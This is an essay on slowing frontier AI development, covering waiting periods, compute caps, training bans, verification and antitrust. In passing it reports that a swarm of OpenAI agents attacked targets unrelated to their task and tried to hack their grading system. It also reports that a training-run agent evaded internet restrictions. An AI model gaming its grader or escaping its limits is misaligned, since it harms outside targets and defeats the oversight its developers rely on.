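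The PATRIOT Act made it easier for the FBI to demand records from companies without a judge's approval. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general checked 77 FBI case files and found that 17 contained possible violations the bureau had not reported. The government used another section of the Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A secret court approved this reading of the law, and the public learned of the programme only from a leak in 2013. The following year, a majority of the federal privacy oversight board concluded that the Act did not authorise it. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

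The CARES Act's problem was fraud. Its main loan programme for small businesses opened a week after the signing, partly because borrowers could certify their own eligibility. In 2023 the Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated that potentially fraudulent borrowers had received more than $200 billion from this programme and another emergency loan scheme, at least 17% of the money paid out. The agency disputed this and gave a much lower figure. Keeping businesses open might have been worth even a large loss to fraud, but a few more days of checks could have prevented some of it.

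These faults came to light partly because Congress had arranged for reviews. It put expiry dates on several of the PATRIOT Act's powers, and ordered the audit of the FBI's demands when it renewed the Act in 2006. The CARES Act set up a committee of inspectors general to track the spending. The June order, by contrast, requires no public report on how many models the government reviews, how long the reviews take or what it decides. The phone-records programme suggests that a mistaken policy can last a long time when the public can't read the rules behind it.

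### What made the action fast

The Commerce Department could move quickly because it didn't have to agree with anyone on what makes a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic was also an unusually easy target because it is an American company and keeps its models on servers it controls. One letter was enough to cut off users around the world, but it would have done little about a model that people had already downloaded.

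Most of the missing protections would have taken very little time to add. A short statement of reasons might take a day to write, and an expiry date takes one sentence. If a threshold had already been published, the Commerce Department could have sent its letter on the same Friday, citing the threshold, explaining how Fable 5 had crossed it, and stating that the letter would lapse after 30 days.

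Agreeing on that threshold is the slow part, and the events of 2026 give little reason to think the government can now do it faster. The agencies met their 60-day deadline for the framework but, if the leaks are accurate, didn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The accord that six AI companies signed in September didn't solve this problem either, because it created no legal duties.

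## Slowing AI development so that institutions can keep up

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development, but no company slowed down much on its own. Each would risk falling behind its rivals, so a lasting slowdown probably needs rules that bind all of them. By outside estimates, the steps one leading company has taken so far would delay the most advanced AI by days or weeks, and the waiting period its chief executive wants in law would delay it by a few months. A few months is long enough to finish an outside review of a model, but not to pass most laws.

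### Why one company won't slow alone

Two companies that would both prefer a slower race can still end up racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose each company either slows down or races, and the numbers below stand for everything it cares about, including profit and safety.

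| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore gets one more point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

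An expected penalty above 1 for racing makes slowing the better choice, whatever the other company does. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by slowing. If both race, each gets −0.5, less than the 0 it would get by slowing. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if regulators catch only one racer in four, the penalty has to be more than 4. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, is far too small to make slowing the better choice.

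About five companies lead the AI race, and one holdout can spoil an agreement to slow down. If each had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five would keep it is only 59%. Companies also do much of their research in private, so a company may not know that a rival has broken the agreement.

Companies also disagree about the danger, so voluntary restraint can leave the least worried company in the lead. If A believes that racing exposes it to a disaster with an expected loss of 2, that belief works like a penalty, and A slows down without any law. If B sees no danger, it races and overtakes A.

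The game also leaves out that companies make this choice repeatedly, which is a reason for hope. Suppose each promises to slow for as long as the other does, and to race forever after a betrayal. Keeping the promise earns 3 in every round, while breaking it earns 4 once and 1 in each later round. A company therefore does better by keeping the promise if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and if one round's lead doesn't decide the whole contest. Secret internal models make a company's progress harder to see, and recursive self-improvement could make one round's lead decisive.

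### From an open letter to draft legislation

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". There were 1,134 of them on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324, including Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist now at Safe Superintelligence.

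Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow AI development alone. Asking only for the means to slow down made it easy for people with very different views of the danger to sign, but left open who should slow down, when and by how much.

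In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress now. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not derive this forecast from a test.

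Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. He believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, limits that companies in democracies agree on with government support, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

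Pachocki had written a few days earlier that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said pacing didn't mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

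On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
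3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. That goes much further than the bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

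Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. Parekh notes that the proposal gives government no role and includes no waiting period or enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

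Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a useful measure of what a model learns in its first, largest training run, but like a threshold based on training compute, it would miss much of the ability the model gains afterwards.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays the use of a new model to develop its successor. If a company produces a new generation of models every four months, and each generation depends on help from the one before, a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen the cycle to about 6.5 months. Progress would fall to 4/6.5, or about 62%, of its former rate.

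If growth in time horizons slowed by the same proportion, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 5.8 months. Over two years, horizons would grow about 17-fold instead of 100-fold. Six generations would take 39 months instead of 24, giving most of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

But the calculation leaves out other progress made during the wait. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, which may be nearly as good. If it let them work at 90% of the speed the new one would allow, a 75-day wait would delay progress by only about seven and a half days. Companies could also use the time to install new chips, collect data and plan experiments, then run all the experiments as soon as the wait ended.

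Two estimates take this into account. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own calculation with the group's latest model.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
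|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The estimates are similar, but both rely on the same group's work, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians with high uncertainty. They also depend on the generous assumptions that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If either assumption is wrong, the delay will probably be shorter.

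Requiring researchers to wait before using a new model slows research more when that model is much better than the last, because they lose more by using the old one. That is also when self-improvement would be most dangerous. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reaction under control. The comparison partly fits because the wait would slow research most when progress was fastest. But a reactor's operators can insert the rods further within seconds, while an agency would need time to justify a longer wait.

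The rule also has to say when the clock starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a version that outsiders could check:

1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints.
2. It sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.
3. For a fixed number of days after that, the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
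4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

The hash would prove that the company was using the version it had filed, but would not rule out secret use. An auditor would also need records of every internal use, or an embedded evaluator who could look for unauthorised work. Training could continue during the wait. annawang thinks a ban on further training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let better methods accumulate and then produce a sudden jump in capability.

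Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The game predicts this, since a long wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too. Even so, the experiment could show whether staff follow the rule and how much research it delays.

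### Limits on research computing

A government could also limit how much computing power companies use for research. In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would do this from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), the bill would cap the percentage of a developer's computing power used for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill also contains a waiting period.

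A cap on computing power slows progress much more if it covers the AI agents doing research as well as their experiments. In Cotra's simple case, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. Halving only the computing power for experiments reduces progress to about 71% of its former rate, and a company could make up the loss by running twice as many AI researchers. If the cap halves both, progress falls to 50%. More efficient agents could still recover some of the lost progress, because they would do more work with the same chips.

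A percentage cap would also loosen as companies grew. A developer allowed to use 30% of its computing power for research could double that research by doubling its total computing power. That might be acceptable if the extra chips mostly served customers, but a lawmaker who wanted a fixed pace would have to lower the percentage regularly. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from ordinary business, and a company could try to pass off an experiment as a service to customers.

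Amodei considered such caps in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap slows it down however good its safeguards are. Lifland prefers the cap because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. They disagree mostly about how reliable safety evidence is. In its October review, METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, which favours the cap for now. If evaluators learn to produce better evidence, thresholds will become more attractive.

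### Power to block training

A power to block training would let the government stop a specific dangerous project, whereas a waiting period delays careful and careless companies alike. The government could act before the model exists, and so before anyone can steal it, misuse it or use it to help with research. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid the kind of secret judgement behind the June order against his own company.

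In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should prepare structured safety documentation before any further frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal because new abilities make AI models hard to predict.

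Regulators might therefore have to choose between approving weak safety cases and blocking nearly every large training run. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, but would still rather leave them to government than to a company deciding about its own product. Deciding in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear would help. An understaffed agency would stop very little if the default were approval, and could accidentally hold up the whole industry if it were refusal.

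### Agreements between states

No country can impose a waiting period on another country's companies, so a worldwide slowdown needs an agreement and a way to verify it. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical tools together. The two governments have taken a small first step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline can help in a crisis but doesn't limit AI development.

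To verify a limit on development, inspectors would first have to find the large computing sites. This is the easier part, because a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. This is harder because the same cluster can serve customers at one time and run experiments at another, and neither side of an agreement would want a rival's inspectors reading its code. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could check compliance partly by counting missiles, but inspectors of AI development would have no such way to count ideas for better training methods.

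Verification also has to be quick. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a secret project each quarter, they have a 76% chance of finding it within a year. That might be enough for a weapon that takes ten years to build. At METR's latest rate, however, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a side that cheated could gain a large lead before the other found out. An agreement would be safer if it limited very large projects, which are harder to hide, and if each side could respond quickly to a breach.

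### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the recent Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

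In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also now monitors every internal use that involves tools.

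These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without ruining itself. They also produced specific repairs, which a pause without a plan would not have done. But they were short. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about 7% in 11 days, the length of the September pause. OpenAI was also fixing failures that could have hurt its own business, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that fell mostly on other people.

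OpenAI chose what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume. Its rivals did not promise to pause too. A longer pause would be much harder to maintain, especially if a competitor released a better model during it.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff for security work and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But research continued, and Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

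### China and the American lead

Many people who worry about the pace of AI still oppose slowing it because China might not slow down too. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for it, and that democracies now have a substantial lead in computing power.

The time that lead provides depends partly on how China responds. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to 62% of their current pace, as in the simple waiting-period example, while Chinese companies don't slow down. The lead shrinks by about 0.38 months every month and disappears after about 16 months. If the American slowdown also caused Chinese companies to slow by half as much, the lead would last about 31 months.

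A slowdown in American AI development would probably slow China somewhat too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Mowshowitz adds that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls. But such controls could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

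The American lead might therefore allow the year or two Amodei hopes for, but not the many years Lifland thinks safe superintelligence will take. Lifland would pause development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would restart it as slowly as the competition allowed. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues, in a related criticism of Amodei's earlier proposals, that rules written by a few rich countries are unlikely to win cooperation from everyone else.

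### Lost benefits, capture and enforcement

Slower AI progress would also harm people by delaying medical treatments. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a treatment would save 300,000 lives a year, a four-month delay would result in 100,000 more deaths.

How much a slowdown would hold back medicine depends on what the rule delays. A ban on releasing models would keep them from doctors and scientists, but Amodei's waiting period would let a company sell a new model for medical research while barring the company from using it to build the next one. Drug approval also takes years, so faster trials might save patients more time than getting a better model sooner. Slower AI development would still eventually leave medicine with less capable tools than it would otherwise have had.

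Axios reported in December 2026 that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would know the rules well because its chief executive had helped design them.

Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on the details. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly hold back the leading companies, and a $1 billion spending threshold like the one in SB 27 would exempt nearly every start-up. Capability thresholds are more open to regulatory capture, because the largest companies would have the most influence over what counts as safe enough. A legislature could reduce this risk by publishing the tests and barring officials for several years from joining the companies they regulate.

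A rule could slow an AI company down without preventing every violation. Some doubt that a slowdown could be enforced, because frontier research takes place on private computers and a few engineers could secretly ask a restricted model for advice. But running thousands of agents leaves records and would be difficult to hide from staff. An evaluator embedded in the company could compare those records with its chip use, and rewarding employees who report violations would make detection more likely. The larger weakness is that a company or country not covered by the rule could end up with the most advanced models.

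### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers saw public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and courts usually require further evidence. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage executives from meeting to discuss an actual agreement to slow down.

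Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages safety cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. One market-leading company has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. To arrange that, the companies would have to discuss the kind of restriction that antitrust lawyers warn them about.

The legal risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions:

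- Each company pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Companies agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests several companies' models, and they all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires companies to run tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities.

The second version probably carries the most antitrust risk, because it rests on a direct agreement between competitors. The third also needs an agreement, although an independent auditor could reduce the risk that companies use the scheme to divide up the market. The last largely avoids the problem, since each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed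 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than a statute, though it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

### The case for a full stop

Some critics think slowing down is far from enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible response is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level. Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that point by at most 84 days.

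AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed an October 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on superintelligence. Violations of a ban on all frontier training would be easier to identify than violations of a speed limit. An inspector who found a large training run would know it was illegal, without having to work out which model had helped to design it or what percentage of the company's chips it used.

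Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The main disagreement is over whether they can. A full stop gives up large benefits for little gain if a few extra months of work can make the next models safe. But if safety needs a scientific discovery that nobody knows how to make, a few months will mostly postpone the danger. A stop would also be the hardest policy to maintain, because the rewards for breaking it would grow as chips and methods improved.

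### What institutions could do with the time

Extra time is useful only if someone uses it to finish a particular task. Outside evaluation is the task that best fits the lengths of wait now under discussion. A 14-day wait would have been too short for any of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, while a 75-day wait would have been long enough for some of them. An agency could therefore set a minimum wait and extend it, with written reasons, when evaluators found something they couldn't explain.

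A waiting period might delay the most advanced AI by five months, but most public institutions need much more time than that. Even California's SB 53 took almost a year, and the EU's standards for high-risk systems have taken far longer. A five-month delay wouldn't give a legislature time to start from nothing, but it could help one that already had a draft bill, a trained agency and working tests.

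Governments would therefore have to start preparing before the slowdown begins. They could hire technical staff, agree on capability thresholds and decide what evidence would justify ending the slowdown early or extending it. They could also help hospitals and other slow-moving organisations pay for software repairs. Diplomats could test ways of verifying limits at a few data centres, so that an agreement with China wouldn't depend on untried methods.

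The work also needs deadlines. If an agency promised to publish its tests within 60 days, legislators could see on day 61 whether it had done so. Without deadlines, companies could spend a waiting period preparing their next models while institutions kept working at their usual pace.
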